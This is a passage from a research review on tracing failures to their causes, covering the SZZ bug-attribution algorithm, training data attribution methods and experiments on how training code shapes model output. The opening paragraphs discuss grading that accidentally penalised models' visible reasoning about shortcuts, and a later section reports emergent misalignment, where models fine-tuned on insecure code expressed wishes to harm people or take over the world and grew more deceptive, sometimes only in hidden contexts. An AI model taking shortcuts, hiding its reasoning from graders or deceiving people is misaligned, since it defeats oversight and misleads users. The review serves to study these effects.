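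Google also had a comparable run in which the grading process could not see the reasoning, and in that run talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty in the other run was applied by accident rather than in response to the model's behavior, so it probably caused the fall in such talk. The evidence about the shortcuts themselves is weaker, because the passage Cheng quotes compares the two runs only on what the model wrote about shortcuts. Models may take more shortcuts as training goes on anyway. There was also only one run of each kind, and Biderman and colleagues point out that even broad findings can depend on the random starting point of training.

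Most accidents lack such a convenient comparison. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of a model's written reasoning to the grading process. The same error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so none of them can serve as an untreated model for the others. Comparing the exposed 8% with the remaining 92% would not solve the problem, even if the exposed reasoning had been chosen at random, because the effects of exposure would spill over to the rest.

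## Tracing a failure back to its source in version history and in training data

Researchers who compare two training runs, or two groups of projects, start from a possible cause and look for its effects. A developer with a broken program usually starts from the failure instead and looks for the change that introduced it. Researchers have automated this kind of search in version histories since 2005, and more recently in training corpora. In both cases the search identifies a possible cause, and someone still has to find out whether the failure would have happened without it.

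### Who last changed the line

The standard method for version histories is the SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who described it in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (2005). It starts with a bug report and finds the commit that fixed the bug, usually by looking for the report's number in the commit message. It then finds the last edit before the fix to each line that the fix changed or deleted, using `git blame` in Git repositories.

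In the paper's example, someone reported bug 42233 on 3 April 2003. The later fix changed lines 20 and 40 of a file and deleted line 60.

| Line | Last editor before the fix | Date of that edit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | John | 12 February 2003 |
| 40 | Kate | 23 May 2003 |
| 60 | Mary | 10 June 2003 |

Kate and Mary made their edits after the bug report, so those edits cannot have caused the bug. That leaves John, whose line divides a number by zero. The algorithm normally rules out edits made after the report, but it keeps one that was itself an attempted fix or that is a valid candidate for some other bug.

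Śliwerski and colleagues tried the algorithm on Eclipse and Mozilla. They reported that changes made on Fridays were the most likely to need a later fix, but in Eclipse this was true of 12.2% of Friday changes and 12.1% of Thursday changes. They also found that commits blamed for bugs touched almost three times as many files as other commits. Part of that difference comes from the method. A commit that edits 500 lines is far more likely than one that edits five to be the last to change some line that a later fix modifies, even if its lines are no more likely to be faulty.

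### How often the blame is right

To test SZZ, researchers need bugs whose origin they already know. For *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021), Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues searched 19.6 million GitHub commits for messages in which a developer named the commit that introduced the bug. They read the 3,585 messages the search returned and kept 1,930. They then ran nine versions of SZZ on the 1,115 fixes in the eight most common languages.

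Precision is the share of blamed commits that introduced the bug, and recall is the share of bug-introducing commits that the algorithm found. F1 combines the two into one score between 0 and 1.

| Version of SZZ | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 39% | 69% | 0.50 |
| Ignores changes to comments and formatting | 45% | 60% | 0.52 |
| Also keeps only the largest candidate | 52% | 45% | 0.48 |
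| Keeps only the most recent candidate instead | 66% | 57% | 0.61 |
| SZZ Unleashed, a public tool | 9% | 72% | 0.16 |

So most of the commits that the basic version flags are the wrong ones. The date rule that cleared Kate and Mary hardly helps. It raised the basic version's precision from 38% to 39% among the 129 fixes with a known report date.

None of the nine versions of the algorithm found the right commit for 311 of the fixes (28%). Many of these were bugs of omission. For example, a programmer might forget to check that a variable holds a value before using it, and the fix adds the check. The added line has no history and the faulty line is unchanged, so the algorithm has nothing to trace. If the same fix also tidies a neighbouring line, the algorithm traces the bug to the commit that last changed that line. It can also wrongly identify a commit that only restored an older version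 of the code.

Refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does, causes a similar problem, because whoever refactors a faulty line becomes its last editor even though the bug was already there. One version of SZZ is designed to detect and skip refactorings, but its precision on the Java fixes was only 35%.

Sometimes the fix is in a different file from the mistake. A programmer may rename a function and forget to update a file that calls it, and the fix then changes the calling file. In the Linux kernel, more than 13% of bug-introducing commits had no file in common with the fix, according to *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023).

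Bug-fixing commits also contain many changes that don't repair the bug. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, recruited dozens of researchers to label every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from Java projects, with four people judging each line. Only 17% to 32% of the changes repaired the bug. Most of the rest were to tests, documentation and other files outside the program itself, so ignoring those files removes most of the problem. Within the program's own code, 66% to 87% of the changes repaired the bug. The ranges are wide because the labellers often disagreed about whether a line was part of the repair.

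These errors add bias as well as noise. Researchers who used SZZ to learn which habits lead to bugs would find few forgotten checks, even if they were common. Rosa and colleagues' figures may not apply to all bugs, because they include only fixes whose developers knew where the bug came from, and those bugs may be easier to trace.

### Misfiled reports and missing links

SZZ also depends on bug reports being labeled correctly. For *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013), Herzig, Just and Zeller spent 725 hours reading 7,401 resolved reports from five Java projects and found that 33.8% of those filed as bugs were something else, such as feature requests. In one, a user of the Tomcat web server complained that the program ignored a setting, and the developers responded by correcting the setting's spelling in the documentation. Because of such mislabeling, 39% of the files that the raw data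 marked as defective had never had a bug.

The 33.8% figure depends on a strict definition of a bug. Herzig and colleagues counted a report about excessive memory use as a request for improvement, though many users would call it a bug. A looser definition would lower the figure, but the differences between projects would still be a problem. The rate was 25% in Jackrabbit and 41% in Rhino, so 100 bug reports would mean about 75 bugs in Jackrabbit and 59 in Rhino. Misfiling can therefore make one project look buggier than another, much as the wording of commit messages could in Ray and colleagues' data.

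The reverse error is a real fix that nobody linked to its bug report. Śliwerski and colleagues could link only 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse to a commit, and 55% in Mozilla. These gaps matter because the linked bugs are not a random sample, as Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009) found in *Fair and Balanced?*. In the Apache web server, developers had linked 63% of the minor bugs they fixed but only 15% of the most severe ones, perhaps because urgent fixes leave less time for record-keeping. If a project fixed 100 bugs of each kind and linked them at those rates, severe bugs would make up 19% of the linked sample (15 of 78) instead of half.

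Bugs closed by more experienced people were also more likely to be linked. In Eclipse, the people who closed linked bugs had already closed a median of 457 bugs, compared with 188 for all fixed bugs. Bird and colleagues warn that a researcher using such data could wrongly conclude that experienced developers make more mistakes.

They could measure these biases because the bug database lists every fixed bug, linked or not. Nobody has such a list of bug-fixing commits. To find out whether the commits that SZZ blames differ from those it never examines, a researcher would have to identify the unlinked fixes by hand.

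*Issues with SZZ* (2019) examined 38 Apache projects and found that only half of the commits SZZ had treated as bug fixes actually fixed a bug.

### Agents that read the history

Language models have made the search much more accurate. *LLM4SZZ* (2025) uses one to pick out the buggy statements in a fix and assess each candidate, which raised F1 by 6.9% to 16.0% over earlier versions. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) gave an AI agent every earlier change to the files that the fix touched, and the agent searched them for short strings it derived from the fix. On data from the Linux kernel, whose developers often record which commit introduced a bug, F1 was 0.54 for the original algorithm, 0.64 for LLM4SZZ and 0.81 for the agent.

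Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, because the kernel's developers publish them in commit messages. Risse and Böhme also tested an earlier, more complicated version of their agent on fixes made after the model's training data ended. Its F1 was 0.81 on these fixes and 0.77 on the older ones, so memorized answers do not explain its success.

Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, gave Anthropic's agent Claude Code a whole repository and no instructions on how to search it. On 79 Java fixes from Rosa and colleagues' data, the agent's F1 was 0.77, compared with 0.39 for basic SZZ. The agent rarely used git blame. In most runs, it read a list of earlier commits and opened the ones that looked relevant.

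In 22 of the 79 cases, Claude Code disagreed with the recorded answer at least once in three attempts. Kondo and colleagues examined these cases and judged that the agent was wrong in six, the recorded answer was wrong in seven, and the other nine were ambiguous. For example, one developer had blamed a commit to iOS code for a bug in Android code. They then corrected or removed the doubtful cases, and the agent's F1 rose to 0.94. That figure is probably too high, because they looked for wrong recorded answers only where Claude Code had disagreed, and any that it had matched still count as successes.

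*SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) avoids doubtful labels by generating artificial repositories in which the answer is certain. Each of its 279 scenarios isolates particular difficulties, so a researcher can see why a method fails. The scenarios cannot show how common each difficulty is in real projects.

### From lines to training examples

A model has no equivalent of git blame, because no record links each part of its parameters to the training examples responsible for it. Training data attribution is an attempt to estimate that link. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) gives the usual definition of an example's contribution, which is how the model's output would change if developers removed the example or gave it a different weight in training. Measuring this directly for every example in a large corpus would take far too much compute, because developers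 would have to retrain the model once per example.

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the answer without retraining. Let z be a training example, n the number of examples and q the output under investigation. L is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability. The estimated change in the loss on q after removing z is

change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

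The gradient, ∇L, is a list of how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Read from right to left, the formula estimates how removing z would shift the parameters and then how that shift would change the loss on q. A positive result means removing z would make the output less likely, so z contributed to it.

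An invented model has a single parameter, θ, the number of seconds it writes for every time limit. Its four training files contain limits of 20, 40, 40 and 100, and its loss on each file is half the squared error. The best value of θ is the average, 50. With this loss, H is 1 and the gradient for the last file is 50 − 100 = −50. The estimated shift from removing that file is −50/4 = −12.5, which gives 37.5. Retraining on the other three files gives 33.3, a shift of −16.7. The estimated shift has the right sign but is a quarter too small. With 1,000 files, it would be only 0.1% too small.

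The formula assumes that training ended at the lowest point of the loss, that this point is unique, and that removing the training example has a small enough effect for a linear estimate to be accurate. The first two conditions hold exactly in the small example but not for a language model. Its developers stop training before it reaches a minimum, and many different parameter settings would do about equally well. Researchers also have to approximate the Hessian, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters.

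Influence functions therefore measure something somewhat different in such a model. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) explains that they approximate the local effect of an example on a model that stays close to the current one, which may differ from the effect of leaving the example out from the start. The paper also describes how Grosse and colleagues applied the method in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters. To reduce computation, they used word overlap to narrow down the training texts before computing any scores. This search can miss an influential file that shares few words with the output, just as SZZ misses a mistake in a file that the fix did not touch.

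### Learning from many trained models

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimate contributions from actual retraining. Researchers train many models, each on a random subset S of the data, and record the outcome f(S) each time, such as the probability of a certain output. They then fit

f(S) ≈ b + Σ τᵢ, adding up τᵢ for every example i in S

Here b is a constant, and τᵢ estimates how much including example i changes the outcome on average. Each model's training examples are chosen at random, as they were for Meeus and colleagues' 1,000 fine-tuned models, so a file's popularity and other traits cannot confound the estimate. However, pretraining a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive.

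TRAK, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2023, reduces the number of models that must be trained to a few. It approximates each trained model's output as a linear function of its parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and calculates attribution scores from the compressed gradients.

*MAGIC* (2025) instead calculates how one particular model's output would respond to a small change in the weight of each training example, following that change through every step of training. This takes a lot of compute because each output it explains requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole training process, but it gives the single-run estimate needed to investigate a released model.

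OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match parts of an output word for word. It does not estimate how those passages affected the output. A long, unusual match is good evidence that the text was in the corpus but, as with copies of historical bugs, it does not show that the model needed that text to produce the output. Text matching also works poorly for bugs of omission. If a model leaves out a safety check, the output contains no text corresponding to the missing check, and a search for the surrounding code will return both safe and unsafe files.

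### Scores against retraining

Researchers can test attribution scores by removing data and retraining. The most common measure is the linear datamodeling score. As *FrED* (2026) describes it, researchers train models on random subsets of the data, predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, and check whether the predictions rank the models correctly. The result is a rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, which is 1 if the order is perfect and about 0 if the attribution scores are useless.

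MAGIC has the strongest reported result. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes MAGIC's predictions of the effects of removing training data as nearly perfect. This suggests that the poor performance of less compute-intensive methods is avoidable, at least when the researcher controls the training run and has the resources to repeat it.

Testing single examples is harder because one example usually has a tiny effect. *LoRIF* (2026) chose 50 examples at random and trained small GPT-2 models with and without each of them. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example. Models with the same seed had the same starting point and the same order of data, so the missing example was the only planned difference. Averaging over the seeds reduced the remaining noise. The design is careful, but measuring the effects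 of 50 examples took 2,550 training runs (50 × 51) of a very small model.

Removing a group of top-ranked examples takes less compute and is closer to what an investigator needs. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrained models from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 examples that its method ranked highest, at most 0.6% of the training set. The loss on the output rose more than when the removed examples were chosen by BM25, a standard text search method, or by two other attribution methods. So the gradients contained information that word matching did not provide, though the test covered only four outputs.

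These tests also provide little evidence about failures in code. The four outputs came from models trained on books. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 random halves of a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each run in its removal tests starts from a pretrained GPT-2 model, so the tests cover only what fine-tuning adds. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches* applies influence functions to code generation, but to detect contaminated sets of prompts rather than to find the training files behind a bug.

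Even an accurate score can mislead someone about why an example matters. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a high-scoring example may share a different feature with the output, one that tends to occur alongside the feature of interest. For instance, an online shop's code may get a high score for an unsafe database query because both are about customer orders, even if the shop's own queries are safe. Herbold and colleagues' mixed commits cause the same confusion in SZZ, because a line in a fix may have nothing to do with the bug.

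Different attribution methods may also identify different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A company sued over its model's output, for example, would have a reason to do this.

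### A thousand unsafe files

Redundancy is a more basic difficulty because it would remain even if every score were exactly right. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 files that build database queries unsafely and 10 that build them safely, and the model writes each kind of query in proportion to the number of files that contain it. With k unsafe files, the share of unsafe queries is k / (k + 10), or 99.0% when k is 1,000.

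Removing one unsafe file lowers this share by about 0.001 percentage points, so by the usual definition each of the 1,000 files contributed almost nothing. Their scores add up to about one percentage point, which implies that without any of these files the model would still write unsafe queries 98% of the time, when in fact it would never write one.

| Unsafe files left | Predicted by adding up the scores | Actual share of unsafe queries |
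|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 999 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 98.0% | 0% |

The 10 safe files would have the largest scores, because removing one of them raises the unsafe share by about 0.1 points, 100 times the effect of removing an unsafe file. An investigator who sorted the corpus by score size would find the files that worked against the failure at the top and the files that caused it far below.

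Scores like these could still do well on the linear datamodeling score. A random half of the corpus would contain about 500 unsafe files and five safe ones, and the share of unsafe queries would usually stay between 98% and 99.6%. The scores could predict those small changes accurately. But every random half would still contain hundreds of unsafe files, so the test would never reveal the error in the bottom row. A high correlation shows that the scores work for random removal, which is very different from deleting every file with a certain flaw.

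Real models do not copy files in exact proportion, but redundancy still lowers the performance of attribution methods, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports from a benchmark that changes one property of a corpus at a time. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that ranking examples by their individual scores ignores interactions between them. One remedy is to score whole groups, but there are too many possible groups to score them all, so the researcher has to decide in advance which files belong together. That would be easy in this example, because the flaw is visible in the code. It would be much harder if the model had learned to write generally careless code from thousands of files with different flaws.

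### Checking a suspect

| | SZZ | Training data attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A commit that repaired the program | An unwanted output |
| Possible suspects | Earlier edits to the repaired lines | Every example in the corpus |
| Reason for suspicion | Being the last edit | A high estimated effect |
| How to check a suspect | Run a test before and after the commit | Train again without the example |

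SZZ starts from a fix, a change that removed the failure. Training-data attribution has no such starting point, because nobody has repaired the data and shown that the model then behaves well. SZZ also has few possible causes to consider, because each line has only one last edit.

The last person to edit a line did not necessarily cause the bug. John may have been correcting a spelling mistake on a line that was already wrong, or another programmer might have written the same bug a week later. But in software, part of this is often easy to check. Kondo and colleagues checked four of their ambiguous cases, in which an earlier commit contained a hidden bug and a later one changed how the program used that code. They ran the same test on the program just before the later commit, just after it and after the fix. In all four cases, the test passed, then failed, then passed again. Only one commit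 separates the first two versions, so the comparison is close to a controlled experiment and shows that the later commit triggered the failure.

It does not rule out the earlier commit as a cause. The failure needed both commits, so removing either would have prevented it. Each has an effect of 100%, and adding the two gives 200%, which overstates their combined effect. For the unsafe files, the sum understates the combined effect. Their individual effects add up to about 1%, even though removing all the files would prevent every failure. Testing possible causes one at a time therefore works when a failure needs every one of its causes, but not when any one of a thousand files would be enough to produce it.

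The check also takes far more computation for a model. Running a test on two versions of a program may take seconds, while the equivalent check for pretraining data requires another training run. An investigator could use attribution scores and text searches to find a group of similar files, but would have to retrain the model without the whole group to learn whether those files caused the failure.

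## Changing the code a model sees, in the prompt, in fine-tuning and in pretraining

Few researchers have changed the code a model sees to test whether that code causes a failure. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, reviewed 114 papers on the quality of training data and of generated code. Of these, 67 linked a problem in the data to a problem in the output. Fourteen papers connected incorrect or obsolete training code with incorrect output, and ten connected vulnerable training code with vulnerable output. These figures include papers that only discuss a link. One of the 67 measured code smells in generated programs and suggested public code as the explanation.

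The review doesn't say how many studies were experiments, but it notes that few isolate one property of a dataset while holding the model and its use constant. Its examples for vulnerable code are a comparison of prompts, Jahanshahi and Mockus's search for outdated files, and an experiment in which researchers planted malicious code in the training data. Only the last of these changed a model's training data. The reviewers scored each candidate paper out of 16 and kept those with at least 10. Causal analysis was worth two points, so a paper could qualify without it.

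Experimenters can change the code a model sees in the prompt, in fine-tuning or in pretraining. Intervening earlier in a model's development costs more but comes closer to showing where its behavior came from.

### Vulnerable code in the prompt

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), tested whether models pick up vulnerabilities from code in their prompts. They took 200 functions with known vulnerabilities of 75 types, along with the patched version of each. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote code after seeing either the vulnerable or the patched version, with otherwise identical instructions.

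About 45% of the output was already vulnerable without the vulnerable version in the prompt. Seeing that version raised the rate by 1.0% to 5.5%, apparently in percentage points, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Results were similar across instructions ranging from following the example's style loosely to copying its patterns exactly. Wu and colleagues conclude that models do not learn vulnerabilities from examples in the prompt.

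That conclusion is too strong. With 200 functions in each group, the 95% interval around a difference of 5.5 points runs from about −4 to +15. The test also treated the two groups as unrelated, although they contained vulnerable and patched versions of the same functions. Across the six models, there were 287 cases in which only the vulnerable version led to a vulnerable program, and about 187 in which only the patched version did. Wu and colleagues describe this as symmetrical, but such an uneven split would be surprising if the version made no difference. It is weaker evidence than the counts suggest, however, because all six models were given the same functions and so the cases are not independent. The counts also imply an average difference of 8.3 points (100 out of 1,200), more than the largest difference reported for any one model, so some of these figures must be wrong or measure different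 things.

A language model seems to have judged which programs were vulnerable. In another test in the same paper, language models recognized vulnerable functions from the same collection with an F1 of only 0.61 to 0.66. If misclassifications are equally common in both groups, they make a real difference between the groups look smaller.

*Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio et al., 2023) proposed a more general way to study how input code affects a model's predictions. The treatment is a property of the code, such as whether it contains a bug, and the outcome is the model's predictions. The method adjusts for other differences between the pieces of code.

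Neither approach can reveal a cause in training, because the model has the same parameters in both groups. If training on unsafe code taught a model to skip a safety check, it will tend to skip the check whichever version it sees, so the habit will cancel out in the comparison. The difference between the groups could be the same whether the 45% baseline came mostly from the training data or hardly at all. Even if a model copied every bug in its prompt, that wouldn't show that it was trained on buggy code, because it might only have learned to imitate examples, which it could learn from flawless code.

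### Removing low-quality code before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it can show what the model learns from a particular set of code. For *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), Improta, Tufano and colleagues collected 4.4 million Python functions with descriptions from The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2. They checked the functions with Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with known problems. Using 686 rules, Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions as low quality, and another 0.84% had syntax errors.

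The researchers fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on all the functions and another on only the clean ones. Both copies then wrote functions from the same 551,641 descriptions.

| | All functions | Clean functions only |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality output | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Output with syntax errors | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Programming problems solved, out of 164 | 51% | 50% |

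Removing about one function in twenty therefore cut low-quality output by 63% and barely changed how often the code worked. In one example, the description was of a function that hashes a vehicle's listing number, turning it into a fixed-length code. The first model used MD5, an outdated method, and the second used the safer SHA-256.

Improta and colleagues report that, among the functions on which the two models differed, the odds of low-quality code were six times as high for the first model. By their figures, the first model alone wrote low-quality code in about 24,100 cases and the second alone in about 3,800. Across all the functions, the odds were 2.8 times as high for the first model.

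The reduction was also uneven. These counts come from the published totals and percentages for each type of problem:

| Type of problem | All functions | Clean functions only | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | 75% |
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | 71% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | 45% |
| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | 32% |

Most of the improvement was in code that works but is untidy or fragile. The effect on security is still large, but the effect on defects is probably smaller than the headline figure.

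Method calls without their parentheses and pointless "if" statements were two of the most common problems in the first model's output, but both were rare in the training data. A model can therefore produce a fault much more often than the fault appears in its training data, so comparing the share of faulty code in the corpus and in the output is a poor way to judge whether one caused the other.

The two models differed in more than the quality of the code they were trained on. The second trained on 257,000 fewer functions, and the removed functions probably covered different topics, such as web requests and file handling, from those that remained. The models also trained for different numbers of steps, because Improta and colleagues saved five checkpoints of each and kept the one that best predicted a separate set of functions. They kept the first model's fourth checkpoint, after about 24,500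 steps, and the second model's last, after 28,861. The experiment did not include a third model trained after removing 257,000 functions at random, which would have shown how much the smaller dataset mattered. It probably mattered little, since the two models solved about the same share of problems.

Semgrep both cleaned the training data and scored the output. When the researchers checked 400 of its warnings by hand, 97.75% were correct, so false alarms are not a serious concern. But nobody measured how many problems Semgrep missed. If the second model learned to avoid only the forms of a mistake that Semgrep recognizes, the score would exaggerate the improvement.

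The largest gap in the evidence is the single training run of each kind. The half a million generated functions establish that these two models differ, but not how much two models trained on the same data would differ. Each run took about 48 hours on three consumer graphics cards, so five runs of each kind would have taken 20 days on the same machine. Even so, ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain a 63% reduction in flagged code when the models were so similar in other ways.

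The experiment also cannot show how much of the remaining 2.16% comes from pretraining. DeepSeek-Coder had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens, which Improta and colleagues could not access or clean. Without any fine-tuning, 7.09% of its output was low quality, so fine-tuning even on the uncleaned functions reduced that share.

Fine-tuning a model on text unrelated to code can make the code it writes worse. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on online comments and counted the security warnings in their code. Warnings increased by 16% after fine-tuning on harmless comments and by 34% after fine-tuning on toxic ones. A researcher who compares a fine-tuned model only with its original version may therefore attribute an effect of fine-tuning itself to the content of the new data. Improta and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two fine-tuned models.

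*Taught by the Flawed* ran a similar but much smaller experiment. It removed 6% of 113,811 Python functions with a security checker, then used five prompts to compare models trained with and without those functions. Most of the generated code did not work, so its security was usually impossible to judge. On one database task, the model trained on filtered code wrote a safer query, though the query repeated the same condition over and over. The evidence is weak, as the paper acknowledges.

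### Insecure code and harmful answers

In the examples so far, exposing a model to bad code led it to write bad code. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on insecure code can also affect how a model answers questions unrelated to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with replies that contained vulnerabilities. The resulting model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

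*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight questions and 6% on 48 others. Betley and colleagues fixed the 48 in advance but picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the better estimate of how often such answers occur, at least for questions like the 48.

Fine-tuning on any data may change a model, so the experiment needed comparisons. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two, one using secure code and the other using insecure code in an educational context.

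| Fine-tuning data | Apparent purpose of the code | Code in the replies | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary use | Vulnerable | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary use | Sound | No |
| Educational | Teaching about security | Vulnerable | No |

The first two rows involve the same kind of task but different code, and comparing them shows that fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce the harmful answers. The first and third rows have the same vulnerable code but different reasons for writing it. The harmful answers disappeared in the third, so the vulnerabilities are not enough either. The harmful answers seem to depend on the assistant giving people dangerous code that they had not asked for. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, deception increased the most, by 23 percentage points, which fits this interpretation.

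The insecure and educational sets contain the same vulnerabilities, and according to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on the educational set write insecure code about as often as those trained on the insecure set. The vulnerable code therefore seems to cause the insecure programs, while the harmful answers also depend on the surrounding request. A researcher who only scanned the training files for vulnerabilities would predict the same effect from both sets and miss the difference in harmful answers. A dataset that kept the code but discarded the requests would lose the difference between the two sets.

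The educational context does not completely remove the broader effect. *Inoculation Prompting* also reports that the educational models gave some harmful answers when the system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) was "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", while the original model gave none. The training may therefore have tied the harmful behavior to a particular context, in which case a test without that context would miss it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment in this way, including mixing the insecure code with examples of good behavior and training on such examples afterwards. It excludes answers that are mostly Python code from its count, so that a model isn't marked as harmful just for replying with a program.

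Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general the effect is. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure or secure code, and repeated this with a second random seed. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each, and another model scored the results from 0 to 10. The table gives the difference in score between the insecure and secure versions, with an asterisk where it was statistically significant.

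| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models showed no significant effect. Schreiber and Goldstein require a significant result from both seeds, so they conclude that only two of the 12 models have consistent emergent misalignment. This rule may make the effect look more erratic than it is. Llama fails the test even though its average gap of about 1.5 is larger than Qwen3-235B's. The gaps did differ between the two seeds, by an average of 0.85 points in these five models. An experiment with a single run of each kind could easily have missed an effect of one point.

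Larger models tended to show a stronger effect, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the gap. This comparison is observational, since nobody assigned model sizes at random, and the largest models come from a few families. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* also notes that the original effect was especially clear in a coding model with 32 billion parameters, so the effect doesn't strictly require a very large model.

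How long a model trains on the code also matters. With either seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, while its other answers were not yet significantly worse than those of the secure version. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend stopping early. But a difference too small to detect may still exist, and under adversarial prompts the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

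The same code may have no such effect in a prompt. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Afonin and colleagues in which examples of bad medical or security advice in the prompt produced harmful answers 2% to 17% of the time, while insecure code produced none. A negative result from a prompt experiment therefore does not reliably predict the effect of fine-tuning on the same material.

### Random copies in pretraining

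Fine-tuning experiments take a model that has already learned from billions of files and train it further on a concentrated set of one kind of code. In pretraining, the same code would be a tiny part of a very mixed corpus. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a set of models for studying the effects of such small parts of a pretraining corpus, but they studied memorization and inserted ordinary text instead of code.

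They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained a standard model on the plain corpus and another on the same corpus with extra texts, including book passages, artificial biographies and test questions. They randomly chose whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before adding the texts, they deleted 7,540 documents that matched them, so a text with zero copies was absent from the corpus. In their study of known bugs, Al-Kaswan and colleagues neither assigned exposure at random nor measured it as cleanly.

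The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, so a single training run could hold thousands of small experiments without harming the model's general ability. With 16 copies of a biography, the larger model trained on the smaller corpus could fill in a missing detail almost every time when given the rest of the biography. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. The effect therefore depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the corpus, and a count of buggy files would be hard to interpret without the corpus size.

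In further runs, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only one part of training. The finished model did not retain texts from the first quarter, but it retained those from the last quarter better than texts spread over the whole run. This agrees with Lesci and colleagues' finding that the most recent texts leave the strongest trace, with the advantage that Wei and colleagues chose when the model saw the texts.

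Wei and colleagues also compared passages from popular and unpopular books. They assigned the number of copies at random, and popularity made no noticeable difference in the smaller models and only a slight one in the larger models. This is mildly reassuring for Al-Kaswan and colleagues' data, since it suggests that popularity matters mainly because people copy popular material. But code may differ from books, because programmers imitate well-known projects much more closely than novelists imitate well-known novels.

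When many texts are inserted into one training run, one text could affect how the model behaves on another. To check for such spillovers, Wei and colleagues trained three models, each with only the copyright, privacy or test material inserted. On that material, each behaved like the model trained with all three. This rules out large spillovers between very different kinds of text, but it is less reassuring about a thousand variants of the same bug, where spillovers would be much more likely.

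Comparing the models with and without insertions also shows how far the effect of an insertion spreads. A single copy of a test question raised accuracy on some tests, but the models generally did no better on unseen questions from the same test, and on one test they did worse. If code worked the same way, a few copies of a bug would lead a model to repeat that bug without writing more bugs of other kinds. The emergent misalignment results suggest that the effect can spread further, but those models were fine-tuned only on insecure code. A small amount of it in pretraining could well have a narrower effect.

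Nobody seems to have published a similar set of models with bugs inserted at random. Part of Hubble would serve as a template. Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, inserted one sentence from each pair at random, and tested which one the model preferred. Researchers could do the same with the 16,899 bugs and fixes that Al-Kaswan and colleagues used, choosing at random whether the corpus contained each bug or its fix. How natural a bug looks could then not affect which version the model was trained on.

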